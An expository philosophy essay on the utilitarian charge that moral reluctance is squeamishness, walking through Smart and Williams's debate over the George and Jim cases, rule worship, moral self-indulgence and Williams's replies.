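# Is Moral Reluctance Mere Squeamishness? The Utilitarian Charge and the Replies

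## Act-utilitarianism, two test cases and the wording of the charge

Utilitarianism is the view that people ought to do whatever will produce the most well-being overall, with every person's life counting equally. *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem* (Venkatesh, 2024) defines it in nearly those terms. The view can therefore require an act that most people would hate to do, such as shooting a prisoner or helping to make a weapon. Many people feel moral reluctance in such a case, a resistance to the act because it seems wrong, and some refuse outright, knowing that others will be worse off for it. A utilitarian may reply that their refusal comes from squeamishness, attachment to a rule or vanity about their own moral purity, rather than from moral insight. A utilitarian can say the same of people who refuse to help build AI systems they think are dangerous, if they would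 do more good by taking part than by staying away.

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from one short book, *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams 1973), which contains an essay for the theory and an essay against it. J. J. C. Smart, a philosopher who worked in Australia, wrote the defence, revising a monograph he had published in 1961. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), a British philosopher who rejected any attempt to codify ethics into a theory, wrote the critique. He had read Smart's essay first but did not answer it point by point. Venkatesh attributes utilitarianism's present unpopularity among moral philosophers largely to Williams's essay, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) calls it "a tour de force of philosophical demolition".

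### What an act-utilitarian believes

Smart defends act-utilitarianism, a label he took from the philosopher R. B. Brandt. On this view, an act is right or wrong only because of how its own consequences affect the welfare of all human beings, or perhaps of all creatures that can feel. Rule-utilitarians instead call an act right if it follows a rule whose general observance has the best consequences. The two views can disagree when following a generally useful rule would do harm in a particular case. Suppose promise-keeping does a great deal of good as a practice, but keeping one particular promise will hurt several people and help nobody. The act-utilitarian would break the promise, but the rule-utilitarian may well keep it.

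Smart does accept rules as rules of thumb. A man who sees someone drowning has no time to wonder whether the swimmer is a dangerous criminal. He knows that saving a drowning man is almost always right, so he jumps in. Smart means his test to apply when a person has stopped to deliberate.

Nobody who deliberates knows for certain what will follow, so an act-utilitarian needs a way to handle chance. Smart says to "maximize probable benefit", which he distinguishes from probably maximizing the benefit. His first edition had blurred the two, and he thanks the philosopher David Braybrooke for the correction. Suppose a rescue team can try one of two plans for ten trapped miners. The bold plan has a 60% chance of saving all ten and a 40% chance of saving none, while the cautious plan will certainly save eight. The bold plan will probably turn out best, since it beats the other six times in ten.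 But if we multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results, the bold plan comes to six lives and the cautious plan to eight. An act-utilitarian of Smart's kind goes by this sum, now called expected value, and so chooses the cautious plan.

Smart also proposed a way to compare acts with uncertain outcomes without a scale of happiness. Suppose an act would give a man called Smith an ice-cream with probability 4/5 and a toothache with probability 1/5. Smart suggested picturing five people just like Smith, four eating ice-cream and one with a toothache, and asking whether you prefer that picture to the one for the alternative act. Nobody can put an actual number on the chance of a new war, however, and Smart conceded that utilitarianism would lack a secure theoretical basis until someone produced an adequate theory of objective probability. He added that ordinary prudence has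 the same problem. He also distinguished the "rational" act, which is the best bet on the evidence, from the "right" act, which in fact turns out best, so a person can act rationally and still, by bad luck, do the wrong thing.

Williams thought that anyone who reasons this way is also committed to what he called negative responsibility. If all that matters is what state the world ends up in, it makes no difference whether I bring about a bad outcome or fail to stop someone else from bringing it about. A person who knows that holding back will lead to a worse outcome than acting would, and who voluntarily holds back, is responsible for that worse outcome, even if it consists of another person's crime. Williams traced the idea to impartiality. Most moralists agree that it cannot matter, morally, whether a harm falls on me or on somebody else. The utilitarian adds that it cannot matter who causes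 the harm either.

Smart might have objected to the word "responsibility". He called the notion of "the responsibility" for an event metaphysical nonsense and wanted to ask instead whom it would be useful to blame. But Williams used the word in a weaker sense, to mean what a person must take into account when she decides what to do. In that sense, an act-utilitarian can hardly reject the doctrine of negative responsibility.

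### George and Jim

Williams tested all this on two invented men.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife has to work to support the family, they have small children, and the strain is harming everyone, especially the children. An older chemist who knows this says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man is not too keen on them either, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will exist even if George refuses. The job would then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably advance the research faster. The older man confides that he is making the offer partly because that man's zeal somewhat alarms him. George's wife, to whom he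 is deeply attached, sees nothing particularly wrong with this kind of research.

Jim, who is on a botanical expedition, wanders into the central square of a small South American town. Twenty Indians, as Williams calls them, are tied up against a wall, facing several armed men in uniform. The captain questions Jim, satisfies himself that he is there by accident, and explains that after protests against the government, his men are about to kill these twenty randomly chosen inhabitants to deter others from protesting. Because Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of the captives himself. If Jim does so, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty as planned. Jim wonders whether he could seize a gun and hold the soldiers off, but any such attempt would clearly end with him and all the captives dead. The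 captives and the other villagers understand the offer and are begging him to accept.

An act-utilitarian tells George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thought an act-utilitarian would also find both answers *obvious*, and that bothered him at least as much as the answers did.

The utilitarian calculation strongly favours accepting the captain's offer. Any captive Jim shoots would have died anyway, so accepting kills no one whom refusing would have saved, and nineteen people live. If the captain keeps his word with probability p, shooting gives 19 × p expected survivors and refusing gives none, so any p above zero favours shooting. Williams himself makes this point about a case with the same structure in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981). He had lost patience with opponents of utilitarianism who escape such examples by saying that one can never trust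 a man who makes threats. Sometimes one can't, but he called this a cop-out as a general line of argument.

The net benefit in George's case is smaller and much less certain than in Jim's. The benefits are the salary, the relief for his wife and children, and whatever the world gains from having a reluctant chemist in the post instead of an eager one. That last gain is the difference between George's pace and his rival's, discounted by the chance that the older man has misjudged the rival. The utilitarian must weigh these benefits against how George will feel going to work every morning. Venkatesh points out that the standard answer depends on the tacit assumption that the job will not depress George so badly that he and his family suffer more than before. The matching assumption for Jim, that the captives have lives worth living, is much safer.

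Utilitarians who dislike a verdict often look for a side-effect that would reverse it. A common one is precedent, the worry that other people will copy the act in circumstances where it does harm. Williams did not think precedent would reverse the verdict on either Jim or George. Jim's predicament is so unusual that it is hard to imagine anyone following his example. George is too obscure to set an example, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about weapons work.

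Williams admitted that both stories are somewhat contrived. George's leaves out the other things he might do, and Jim's starts with the firing squad already in place, so that nobody can ask how Jim came to be in that position. Williams used the stories to ask his readers "do you really accept utilitarianism's way of looking at the question?", not as counterexamples. He thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, though wrong about George.

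### Three accusations

If Jim refuses and Pedro shoots all twenty, a utilitarian can criticize Jim's reasoning, his feelings or his motive. People tend to confuse these three complaints.

Smart's complaint about reasoning is that some people engage in rule worship, which means keeping a generally useful rule even when they know that keeping it does more harm than good. He first directs this charge at rule-utilitarians, who claim to care about human happiness and so, in his view, should not sacrifice it to a rule. He also directs it at deontologists, who hold that certain duties bind us whatever the consequences. He accuses deontologists of heartlessness as well, because they seem to him to put abstract conformity to a rule ahead of preventing avoidable suffering.

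The charge of squeamishness is a complaint about feeling. Williams words it on the utilitarian's behalf, though readers often wrongly credit it to Smart, who wrote the utilitarian half of the book. Williams has been asking how much Jim's distress at shooting someone should weigh against nineteen lives, and he remarks that one could call a refusal "a kind of self-indulgent squeamishness". The suggestion is that Jim's resistance is only an unpleasant feeling, which he ought to get over. Williams goes on to reply to this appeal, but he calls it a powerful weapon. Smart finished his essay before Williams wrote the one with George and Jim in it, and he accuses his opponents of rule worship and heartlessness. Heartlessness is close to the opposite of squeamishness, since a heartless man feels too little for the victims and a squeamish man feels too much about his own part in the act. When Smart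 mentions squeamish people, he speaks well of them and says that a utilitarian might quite consistently want to have them around.

The complaint about motive is moral self-indulgence, which means that the refuser acts out of concern for his own virtue or self-image and not for the people at the wall. Williams discussed this complaint in the later essay, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who had written in 1975 of a possessive attitude to one's own virtue. In 1973 the word "self-indulgent" had appeared right next to "squeamishness", so readers have understandably treated the two as one charge. In the later essay Williams separates them. He insists that to accuse someone of moral self-indulgence is to impute a specific kind of motive, and he mentions squeamishness only in passing, as a form of weakness.

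Jim could be guilty of any one of these charges and innocent of the others. He would clearly be guilty of rule worship if he were calm and gave no thought to himself, but held that one must not kill the innocent and declined to ask what the rule is for, even when following it means nineteen more deaths. Or he might agree that he ought to shoot, raise the rifle, and find that he cannot do it, though no rule is stopping him and he is not admiring himself. Or he might be calm and indifferent to rules, but refuse because he likes to think of himself as a man who has never killed anyone.

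A defence that clears one of these men may not clear another. Arguing that rules deserve respect even in hard cases does not help the Jim who could not pull the trigger. He might be defended on the ground that his horror reflected something true, but that does not help the Jim who was thinking about how he would see himself. Some of the accusations are also easier for an onlooker to prove than others. People can check a man's reasoning if he states it, but Williams warned that it is not at all easy to tell which motive is at work, in somebody else or in oneself, even though he thought the distinction between motives clear enough in principle.

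## Rule worship: Smart's objection to keeping a rule that does harm

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (his terms at the time for act- and rule-utilitarianism), imagined a rule, R, that gives the best possible results in 99% of cases. Anyone who is short of time or doubts his own impartiality should follow R, because it is an extremely good bet. But suppose a person has worked out the consequences, has perfect faith in the impartiality of his calculations, and knows that breaking R will do more good this time. Smart thought it "monstrous" to say that he should still obey. He argued that this would turn R into an idol, and called it "superstitious rule-worship", which was easy to explain psychologically but was not the rational thought of a philosopher.

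### The argument

Smart's half of Smart and Williams has a shorter version, aimed at the rule-utilitarian:

1. A rule-utilitarian recommends rules because he ultimately cares about human happiness.
2. In this case, he knows that keeping the rule will produce less happiness than breaking it.
3. If he wants a rule only for the sake of happiness, he has no reason to keep it where he knows that keeping it costs happiness.
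4. So it is irrational for him to keep the rule here.

Most objections are to the third premise. A rule-utilitarian may say that keeping the rule does good in most cases. Smart thought this irrelevant to a case in which keeping it does harm. He wrote that one might as well say a man should play for Australia because all his brothers have. The rule-utilitarian may instead say that it is better for everybody to keep the rule than for nobody to. Smart replied that some people can keep a rule while others break it, so these are not the only two possibilities.

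John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, had compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables that saves sailors from doing astronomy at sea. Smart thought the comparison misleading, because the almanac always matches the full calculation, while moral rules have exceptions. To make the two cases alike, he imagined an almanac that gives the right position only 99% of the time. A sailor in a hurry would still use it. But if he had done the full calculation and got a different position, he would be foolish to steer by the almanac unless he thought he might have made a mistake in his arithmetic.

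Smart argued that even the rule in Britain and Australia to drive on the left does not give drivers a reason to do so just by existing. He thought a rule of the road was only evidence about what other drivers will do. In a country of "super-anarchists", who always did the opposite of what they were told, a sensible driver who knew that the rule was to keep left would keep right.

The argument is weaker against a deontologist, who rejects the first premise. He doesn't think promises bind us only because keeping them makes people happy. Smart assumed that basic moral principles express attitudes and cannot be proved, so he could only appeal to his readers' benevolence and say that promise-keeping seems too much a product of human convention to be an ultimate principle. He conceded that a philosopher like Sir David Ross, who believed we can simply see that certain duties are real, could resist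 this appeal. Smart can therefore accuse the rule-utilitarian of inconsistency, but he can show at most that he and a consistent deontologist care about different things.

### A promise on a desert island

In Smart's best-known example, he promises a friend dying on a desert island that he will see that the friend's fortune goes to a jockey club. Only Smart gets home, and he gives the money to a hospital, which can do more good with it. In the 1973 version, the fortune is a hoard of gold, the club is the South Australian Jockey Club, and the Royal Adelaide Hospital badly needs a new X-ray machine. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it cannot weaken anyone's faith in promises, which is the harm that would normally stop an act-utilitarian from breaking one.

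Smart acknowledged that breaking the promise would still have some bad effects. He would become slightly less reliable as a keeper of promises, and he would have to lie whenever someone asked what his friend had wanted. He was "pretty sure" that in practice he would keep the promise. He also thought that if somebody learned he had broken it, perhaps from a note washed ashore in a bottle, it would be rational for that person to condemn him, even though breaking it had been rational. He was following the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who treated praising or blaming an act as a further act with its own consequences.

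The example works against anyone who thinks that promises matter only because people need to rely on them. But someone else might keep the promise because he gave this particular man his word, a reason that holds even if nobody else knows about the promise. He is not following a rule for its own sake. Smart would point to the people dying of painful tumours whom the gold could have saved, and perhaps that should change the promiser's mind. If so, his mistake was giving the patients too little weight rather than forgetting the rule's purpose.

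### Fuel rationing in wartime

Brandt devised a case that is more awkward for Smart, because the person who breaks the rule does so for his own comfort. In wartime, the British government asks people to save gas and electricity by heating their homes to no more than 50°F. A utilitarian Frenchman living in England reasons that almost everyone will comply, that a few warm houses will do no harm, and that he will be much more comfortable at 70°F. He concludes that turning up his heating will increase the general happiness.

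Smart accepted that the Frenchman ought to use the fuel if he could keep it secret. He also thought the Frenchman should agree that others ought to condemn and punish him if they found out. Smart saw that this conflicts with what most people think, but said a consistent utilitarian must be willing to answer, "So much the worse for common sense ethics!"

Brandt objected that the results would be disastrous if everyone reasoned like this. Smart replied that the Frenchman's reasoning includes the fact that very few people do. That answer fails in a country made up entirely of act-utilitarians, where each person's best choice depends on what all the others choose. For that country Smart borrowed an idea from game theory. Each person could leave the decision to chance, for example by throwing dice and disobeying only after a certain number of successive sixes. Suppose there are m people and each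 disobeys with probability p. Write pₙ for the resulting chance that exactly n of them disobey, a for what each gains from a warm house, and f(n) for the damage to the country when n people disobey. The expected benefit is then

V = p₁(a − f(1)) + p₂(2a − f(2)) + … + pₘ(ma − f(m))

and the best p is the one that makes V as large as possible.

Suppose a town has 1,001 households, n cheats do n² units of damage (so ten cheats do 100), and each cheat gets a warm house worth 21 units. If everyone cheats, the town gains about 21,000 units of comfort and suffers about a million units of damage. If nobody cheats, it gains and loses nothing. The best p, the probability that each household cheats, is 1 in 100, which gives about ten warm houses and an expected net gain of about 100 units. Smart thought that in realistic cases p would be so close to zero that people would not bother with the dice and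 would just obey.

This deals with the worry about disaster, but it does not answer the complaint that the Frenchman is taking advantage of neighbours who are sitting in the cold. Someone who keeps his own heating down because cheating would be unfair to them has a reason other than reverence for a government request. Smart partly admitted this when he wrote that a deontologist who adds only principles of justice and fair distribution to the utilitarian principle is harder to argue against than one like Ross.

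### Whether anyone can recognise an exception

Smart's second premise is that the person *knows* that keeping the rule will do more harm than good. G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher who also judged acts by their consequences, thought that nobody ever knows this. If a rule is useful in the great majority of cases, breaking it on a given occasion is probably wrong. We know little about the effects of our acts, and when we are tempted to break a rule, we usually want something that breaking it will bring. Moore accepted that some exceptions surely exist, but he argued that we can never tell which cases they are, so we should never break a rule that is both generally useful and generally practised.

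Smart agreed that bias is a real danger. An unhappily married man considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children, so he may do better to trust conventional morality than his own calculations. But Smart thought that Moore had overrated both the usefulness of rules and our tendency to unconscious bias. He also called Moore's argument from probability faulty in detail, but didn't say how.

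Moore may be wrong to infer from the rarity of exceptions that nobody can recognise them. Suppose a rule is best in 99% of cases, and a man looks at 10,000 cases. He spots 95% of the real exceptions and mistakes 5% of the ordinary cases for exceptions. He will correctly identify 95 exceptions but misjudge 495 ordinary cases, so when he thinks he has found an exception, he has only about a 16% chance of being right. Moore's advice seems sensible for him. But if he mistakes only one ordinary case in a thousand, the chance rises to about 90%. Even at 16%, breaking the rule does more good than harm on average if a justified breach does more than about five times as much good as an unjustified one does harm. Moore's "never" is therefore too strong, because whether to trust the rule depends on how well the person judges and on the size of the possible gain and loss.

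Smart did not accuse Moore of rule worship. Moore keeps the rule because he thinks it is the best available guide to the best consequences, and he would deny knowing that this case is an exception.

On the largest questions Smart came closer to Moore. In Smart and Williams he imagined a deontologist who says that strict rules are the humane ones because they protect mankind from tyrants who let millions starve for the sake of future generations. Smart replied that such measures would be right if they were known to be the only way of saving hundreds of millions from something worse, just as a commander may rightly sacrifice a patrol to save a company. But he thought that large-scale predictions are impossible. Neither Bentham nor Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb, and Smart said that with the future so uncertain, a man would have to be mad to sacrifice the present to it "in a big way".

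### Lyons and Hooker on amending the rules

A rule-utilitarian could also protest that he would amend any harmful rule. The philosopher David Lyons argued in 1965 that if he kept improving his rules this way, he would end up approving exactly the acts that an act-utilitarian approves. If breaking R would do more good in circumstances C, then "do R except in C" is a better rule than R, and the same holds for every other exception. Smart went further, suspecting that the only adequate rule would be "maximize probable benefit", which is act-utilitarianism itself, because no list of exceptions can cover every unforeseen contingency. A rule-utilitarian who stops amending before that point is open to the charge of rule worship.

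Brad Hooker, a leading recent defender of rules, thinks there is a good place to stop adding exceptions. He prefers the broader term rule-consequentialism, since rules might be judged by how fairly they spread benefits as well as by total welfare. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, he answers Lyons's argument by saying that we should compare rules by what happens when a society teaches and accepts them, not just when people comply. Suppose a simple code would be worth n once people had accepted it, and a more complicated and demanding code would be worth n + 5. If getting a new generation to absorb the code takes away 1 for the simple code and 7 for the complicated one, the simple code wins, by n − 1 to n − 2. A rule against stealing with a long list of exceptions would also tempt people to decide that one of the exceptions covered them, and their neighbours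 would feel less secure. So the best code will have few exceptions, and following it will sometimes do less good than breaking it.

Hooker's code includes a rule that one must prevent disaster, even by breaking other rules. A review of his book *Ideal Code, Real World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example that one may lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Hooker is still not an act-utilitarian, because this rule applies only when a great deal more good is at stake, whereas an act-utilitarian would lie for a slight gain. But Hooker admits that it is unclear what counts as a disaster, especially when the only way to prevent one is to harm an innocent person.

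Smart could still ask why someone who cares about good consequences should keep the simple rule when he can see that it does harm, even if the harm is less than disastrous. Wiland (2010), in *The Incoherence Objection in Moral Theory*, treats Smart's complaint as one instance of a more general charge of incoherence against moral theories. Hooker rejects Smart's first premise, arguing that a rule-consequentialist need not have maximizing the good as his overriding aim. He may want above all to act in a way he can defend impartially, and believe that keeping the best code of rules is the way to do that. He is then consistent when he keeps a rule even though doing so reduces welfare somewhat.

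Hooker then needs another argument for his rules. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he argues that rule-consequentialism fits our most confident moral convictions better than its rivals do and gives an impartial justification for those convictions. Most of us believe, for instance, that it can be wrong to murder someone even if the murder would do slightly more good than harm. He says we can't defend rule-consequentialism by arguing that people will produce the best consequences if they believe in it. That argument assumes that morality aims at the best consequences, which many people deny, and a belief can be useful without being true.

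This protects Hooker from Smart's argument. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* (2016), agrees that the charge of incoherence applies only to people who defend rules out of an overarching commitment to maximizing the good. But Law (1999) points out that without this commitment it is harder to explain why anyone should be a rule-consequentialist. Smart would also have disliked Hooker's method. He was inclined to test particular moral convictions against a general principle rather than the reverse, though he admitted feeling drawn both ways.

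### The gas bill, and whether Smart's theory is advice

Williams agreed with part of what Smart said about rules. He thought that if their main purpose is to save time, they work on what he called the "gas bill" model. Suppose a gas company sends out 1,000 bills, and ten contain mistakes that each cost the company £50. Checking every bill would cost £2,000, at £2 a bill, and would save only £500, so the company should let the mistakes go. But if a clerk happens to have pulled out a bill and seen the mistake, the company has already paid for that check, and it would be silly to post the bill uncorrected. In the same way, a person who has already noticed that a rule of thumb will do harm gains nothing by following it.

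The company knows in advance that some of its bills are wrong, though not which ones. Similarly, anyone who adopts a rule of thumb knows that he will sometimes do what an act-utilitarian calls the wrong act, but he has a good utilitarian reason to adopt it anyway. Smart extended this thought beyond rules. He did not want a man who sees that his wife is tired to stop and calculate before offering to wash the dishes. He could say that act-utilitarianism explains what makes an act right, and that the man need not have it in mind. Most philosophers who judge acts by their consequences now say something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually advise people to decide by familiar rules, because people lack information, make biased calculations and need to be able to trust one another.

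Williams argued that Smart could not consistently say this. An act-utilitarian and a rule-utilitarian can agree about how much good a rule or habit does, so they differ over which acts to call right. But Smart has few uses for the word "right". He doesn't need it for praise and blame, since he gives those according to the good they will do. He also has little need for it in judging past acts, because utilitarians see little point in regretting them. He is left with using it to answer someone who asks what the right thing to do is. Telling him that it is the act with the best consequences helps him only if it means he should ask which act that is. Williams concluded that Smart's theory is advice about how to decide. If Smart withdraws the advice and asks only that people think in whatever way has the best results, it may turn out that hardly anyone should think like a utilitarian, and Williams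 saw no reason to keep calling that position utilitarianism.

One could reply that people can also use the utilitarian standard to decide which habits to form. A mother might work out that it is best to teach her son never to lie, knowing that he will occasionally tell a harmful truth. She is using the standard even though he isn't, and R. M. Hare later built a theory on this kind of division. But the reply does little to support Smart's charge of rule worship, which is a complaint about how a person decides. If act-utilitarianism were only a standard for judging acts, Smart could say that someone who kept a harmful rule acted wrongly, but he could not call that person irrational for deciding by the rule, since deciding by rules might be the best policy for that person.

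### Whether Jim is following a rule

Jim has none of the excuses that Moore or the gas company could offer. He has stopped to think, and the captain has told him how many people will die either way. So Smart's argument applies to the calm Jim who cites a rule against killing, if he thinks the rule exists to keep innocent people alive.

But Williams never says that Jim has a rule in mind. Jim may recoil from shooting a man who is tied to a wall and have no settled view about killing in war or in self-defence. An onlooker could sum up his behaviour as "never shoot a captive", just as they could sum up jumping back from a snake as "keep away from snakes". Neither person is consulting a rule, so this Jim has none to give up. A utilitarian might reply that he absorbed a rule in childhood and now feels it instead of thinking it, but that would explain where his feeling came from without showing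 a flaw in his reasoning.

Williams does not defend an absolute rule against killing either, since in Smart and Williams he rejects the idea that certain acts are obligatory whatever the consequences. He wants Jim to take seriously the difference between killing someone himself and acting in a way that leads Pedro to kill someone. He also doubts that Jim would have time to reach a reasoned decision, or that it would even be decent to try. The presence of the people at the wall might simply affect him. A utilitarian who thinks this Jim is making a mistake has to find fault with the feeling itself.

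## Squeamishness: what the accusation says and Williams's reply

A medical student who faints at her first dissection is squeamish. She doesn't think dissection is wrong. She chose the course, knows the donor consented, and would like to be able to watch, but she can't bear to see the knife go in. Squeamishness, in this sense, is a tendency to let an unpleasant feeling deter one from doing something one has no real objection to. Her teachers will probably tell her that she'll get used to it, which is sensible advice because the only problem is how she feels.

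Squeamishness is easy to confuse with physical disgust, fear, weakness of will and conscientious objection. Disgust is a reaction, and a nurse who finds an infected wound revolting but dresses it anyway is disgusted without being squeamish. A man who won't enter a burning house because the roof may fall on him is afraid for himself. Weakness of will means failing to do what one judges best, and squeamishness is only one of its causes. Someone who resolves every evening to ring his father and apologise, but watches television instead, is weak-willed but not squeamish. A conscientious objector, such as a pacifist who goes to prison rather than join the army, refuses because he believes the act is wrong, and he may feel calm about it.

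Nobody has threatened Jim, so he isn't afraid for himself. Whether he is squeamish depends on details that Williams left out. If Jim thinks he ought to shoot but can't because the sight of the man's face makes his hands shake too badly, he is like the student. If he thinks that shooting a man who is tied to a wall would be murder, even on the captain's terms, he is more like the pacifist, though his hands may be shaking just as badly. In the first case, he would be glad of a pill to steady his nerves. In the second, he would say that his nerves are not the problem.

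Some philosophers would doubt that the Jim who "thinks he ought to shoot" really thinks so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. M. Hare held that a genuine moral conviction overrides a person's other motives. He concluded that someone who says "I ought to" and then doesn't is either being irrational or does not fully accept what he said. On that view, Jim's failure of nerve may be a sign that he still has an objection he hasn't put into words.

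### Refusing, checking again and feeling bad afterwards

Jim's reluctance could also affect what he does in several ways. He might refuse outright. He might take his reluctance as a reason to check again, and ask the captain to repeat the terms or look for a way to save all twenty. Or he might shoot, believe he did the right thing, and have nightmares for years.

The accusation of squeamishness fits the refusal best, because nineteen people who could have lived die as a result. Checking again does little harm unless the captain loses patience. The Jim who shoots and has nightmares has done everything a utilitarian asked of him, and it would be strange to call him squeamish for minding. Williams thought such distress could be entirely reasonable. He imagined a driver who has run over a child through no fault of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that there would be something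 obtuse about telling this driver not to feel bad because it wasn't his fault. His feeling is usually called agent-regret, which is regret about something one did oneself, whether or not one was to blame. In his later essay on moral self-indulgence, Williams mentions that people may take someone's distaste for such an act as a reassuring sign of good character.

Marshall (2025), in *The Meaning of Integrity*, reads Williams's critique as mainly about whether such misgivings are rational. On this reading, Williams thinks that even if a moral system implies it would be best to execute one innocent person to save nineteen, it is not irrational for the person who has to do it to feel torn, because people have ethical feelings and beliefs that no such system can accommodate. One can accept this and still think that Jim should shoot.

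### The appeal as an argument

The squeamishness appeal, aimed at a Jim who refuses, can be set out in steps:

1. Shooting has better results than refusing.
2. What holds Jim back is a feeling.
3. A feeling counts only as an unpleasant experience for the person who has it.
4. One man's unpleasant experience is a small thing beside nineteen deaths.
5. So Jim should get over the feeling and shoot.

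Only a utilitarian, or someone with a similar theory, has a reason to accept the third step, which says that the unpleasantness of dread is the only thing about it that matters to the decision. Scientific American's *Incoherent ethical claims that give philosophers a bad rap* explains the reasoning behind this step. For someone who judges acts by their consequences, bad feelings about a decision are further bad consequences, but nobody needs to have them to work out what to do.

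If we grant the third step, the sum is very one-sided. Suppose Jim and each captive have forty good years left. Shooting one captive saves 19 × 40 = 760 good years. If the memory of the shooting makes all of Jim's remaining years worthless to him, he loses 40 good years, and shooting is still ahead by 720. For refusal to come out better, each of Jim's remaining years would have to be more than eighteen times as bad as a good year is good.

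Jim's distress makes some difference if he doubts the captain's word. When only lives counted, any chance that the captain would keep his promise favoured shooting, but if shooting would also ruin Jim's life, that chance must be more than 40/760, or about 5%. Even this calculation exaggerates the harm to Jim from shooting, because refusing would be horrible for him too. He would watch twenty people die, and Williams imagined the relatives telling him afterwards, truthfully, that he could have prevented it.

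Williams gave the utilitarian further reasons to discount Jim's distress. If Jim feels terrible because he thinks he did wrong, then by utilitarian standards he is mistaken and his distress is confused. If he knows he did right and feels terrible anyway, his feelings help nobody, and a utilitarian who gave them much weight would be encouraging them. At most, they are the feelings of one man. George's feelings are a larger part of what the utilitarian has to weigh, and misery at work is easier to compare with a salary than with nineteen deaths. The squeamishness appeal therefore has much less force against George.

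People who aren't utilitarians can also accuse Jim of squeamishness. An old soldier might tell him that it is dishonourable to let people die to spare his own feelings. Williams pointed out that a utilitarian can't consistently say this, because the soldier condemns Jim's self-indulgence for being shameful and not for its effects.

### Williams's dilemma

Williams asked what the appeal could do for Jim, given how Jim already sees his situation.

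If Jim does not see the situation as a utilitarian would, then to him his horror expresses the thought that shooting this man would be wrong, and is not just a nasty experience like seasickness. Williams agreed that one may ask Jim whether this thought is correct and whether he is fully serious about it. But calling him squeamish doesn't help to answer either question. Someone who does so is telling him to regard his horror as an unpleasant experience, and while he regards it that way he is no longer considering whether his thought is true.

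Suppose a juror feels uneasy about voting to convict because she isn't sure the only witness could see the defendant's face. The foreman tells her that her unease is just an unpleasant feeling, and one person's discomfort is trivial compared with the cost of a retrial. He may be right about how little her discomfort matters, but he hasn't addressed her doubt about what the witness could see.

Now suppose that Jim does see the situation as a utilitarian would. Then he already regards his horror as one man's bad experience, which weighs next to nothing against nineteen lives. He has already concluded that he should shoot, so nobody needs to tell him to get over his horror for the sake of the better result.

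So the appeal either doesn't address Jim's reason or tells him what he already believes. Williams concluded that it does not add "a hitherto neglected consideration" to the argument. Anyone who makes it is inviting Jim to look at everything, including his own feelings, from the utilitarian point of view, and Jim can decline. Smart is in an especially poor position to object, because he thought basic moral principles express attitudes. That view ties a person's feelings to his moral views even more closely than Williams's reply requires.

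Yet the appeal can be very unsettling. Williams thought this was because we are, at least in part, not utilitarians, rather than because we are utilitarians who aren't sure how much our moral feelings should weigh in the sum. People understand right and wrong partly through such feelings, and through a sense of what they could or couldn't live with. Someone who hears that his horror at killing a man is mere squeamishness begins to look at it from outside, as he might look at a headache. The horror then seems trivial, even though it was part of how he understood what the killing would mean. Williams said that a person who comes to see all his moral feelings this way loses his integrity, in the literal sense of being whole.

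A less flattering explanation is that people who are called squeamish may be unsettled because they suspect it is true. Most people have at some time put off an unpleasant duty and found a principle to excuse the delay. Williams's account does not rule out this explanation, and both could apply to the same person.

### The prejudiced majority

So far the utilitarian has counted Jim's distress and found it too small to matter. Williams also argued that a strict utilitarian should not count it at all. This is surprising, because utilitarians usually pride themselves on taking people as they are and counting every kind of happiness and unhappiness.

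Williams imagined a society with a small racial minority. Apart from how the other citizens feel about them, its members do no particular harm, and perhaps a little good. But the majority are so prejudiced that they find it very disagreeable to see them, or even to know they are there. Attempts to change the majority's feelings would take a long time and probably wouldn't work, and somebody proposes removing the minority instead.

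Suppose the minority has 1,000 members, who would each lose 100 units of well-being if the government expelled them, a total of 100,000. The other 99,000 citizens would each gain 2 units from no longer having them around, a total of 198,000. If every unit counts, expulsion produces a net gain of 98,000.

A utilitarian would presumably find this conclusion embarrassing. Williams thought the utilitarian should be embarrassed by the reasoning as well. Without the majority's feelings about the minority, the sum is clearly against expulsion, so the majority's hostility is irrational by the utilitarian's own standards. He would try to discount such a feeling in himself, so it seems unreasonable for him to give it full weight in his neighbours. He therefore has good reason to adopt a rule of ignoring any discomfort that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian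 standards. This rule excludes the 198,000 units, so the minority can stay.

But the same rule applies to Jim. Leaving his feelings aside, shooting comes out ahead by nineteen lives. If Jim is distressed because he thinks shooting is wrong, his distress also rests on a view that is irrational by utilitarian standards, so it should count for nothing. The same goes for George, if taking the job comes out best leaving his feelings aside. A 2009 handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* asks whether a utilitarian should take account of feelings that result from irrational value judgements, and answers, "certainly not!"

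The rule does not exclude everything that Jim might suffer. He may have nightmares about the noise and the blood whatever he believes about right and wrong, and these still count. It is hard to tell how much of a person's distress depends on his moral views, and the part that does can be as damaging as the rest. A man who breaks a foolish taboo he sincerely believes in may be ill with guilt for years. Under the rule, a utilitarian must ignore this real harm when deciding what the man should do.

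Dryer (1975), in *Utilitarianism, For and Against*, a review named after the book, thought that Smart, at least, could not consistently follow such a rule. Edward (2026) summarizes the argument in *Bernard Williams secondary literature summaries*. Smart would say that an attitude like Jim's repugnance is ill-founded because it leads to less satisfaction overall. To show this, he has to leave out the satisfactions and dissatisfactions that the attitude itself produces, on the ground that they are ill-founded too. But then he needs some other way of telling which attitudes are ill-founded, and Dryer concluded that Smart's utilitarian, by relying on one, "ceases to be a utilitarian". Dryer thought this objection applied only to Smart's version of the theory, which recommends that anyone who stops to deliberate should consider only which act would produce the most happiness.

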